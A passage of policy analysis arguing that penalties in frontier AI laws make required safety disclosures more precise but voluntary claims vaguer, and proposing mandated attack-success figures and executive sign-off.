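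Consumer law creates a similar incentive. American courts often treat vague praise, such as a claim to be "committed to safety", as sales talk that no reasonable person relies on. A company that says its filter blocked 99% of attacks can lose a lawsuit if the true figure was 80%, but it will usually win if it only called the filter "robust".

But large developers can't always stay silent, because they have to summarise their risk assessments in their release reports. A summary that left out the worst result could itself be misleading. The good-faith exception also protects a researcher whose honest, well-founded estimate proves wrong.

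Penalties therefore probably make required statements of fact more accurate, but promises and voluntary remarks vaguer. Legislators could get more of the gain in accuracy by specifying the facts a company has to state, such as the number of attempts to defeat a safeguard and how many succeeded, because a company that has to give numbers can't just call the safeguard "robust".

They could also require a named executive to sign the answers. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of US-listed companies have had to certify their financial reports, and those who knowingly certify a false report can go to prison. The fines in the three frontier laws apply to the developer, so the executive who approved the statement would pay nothing.
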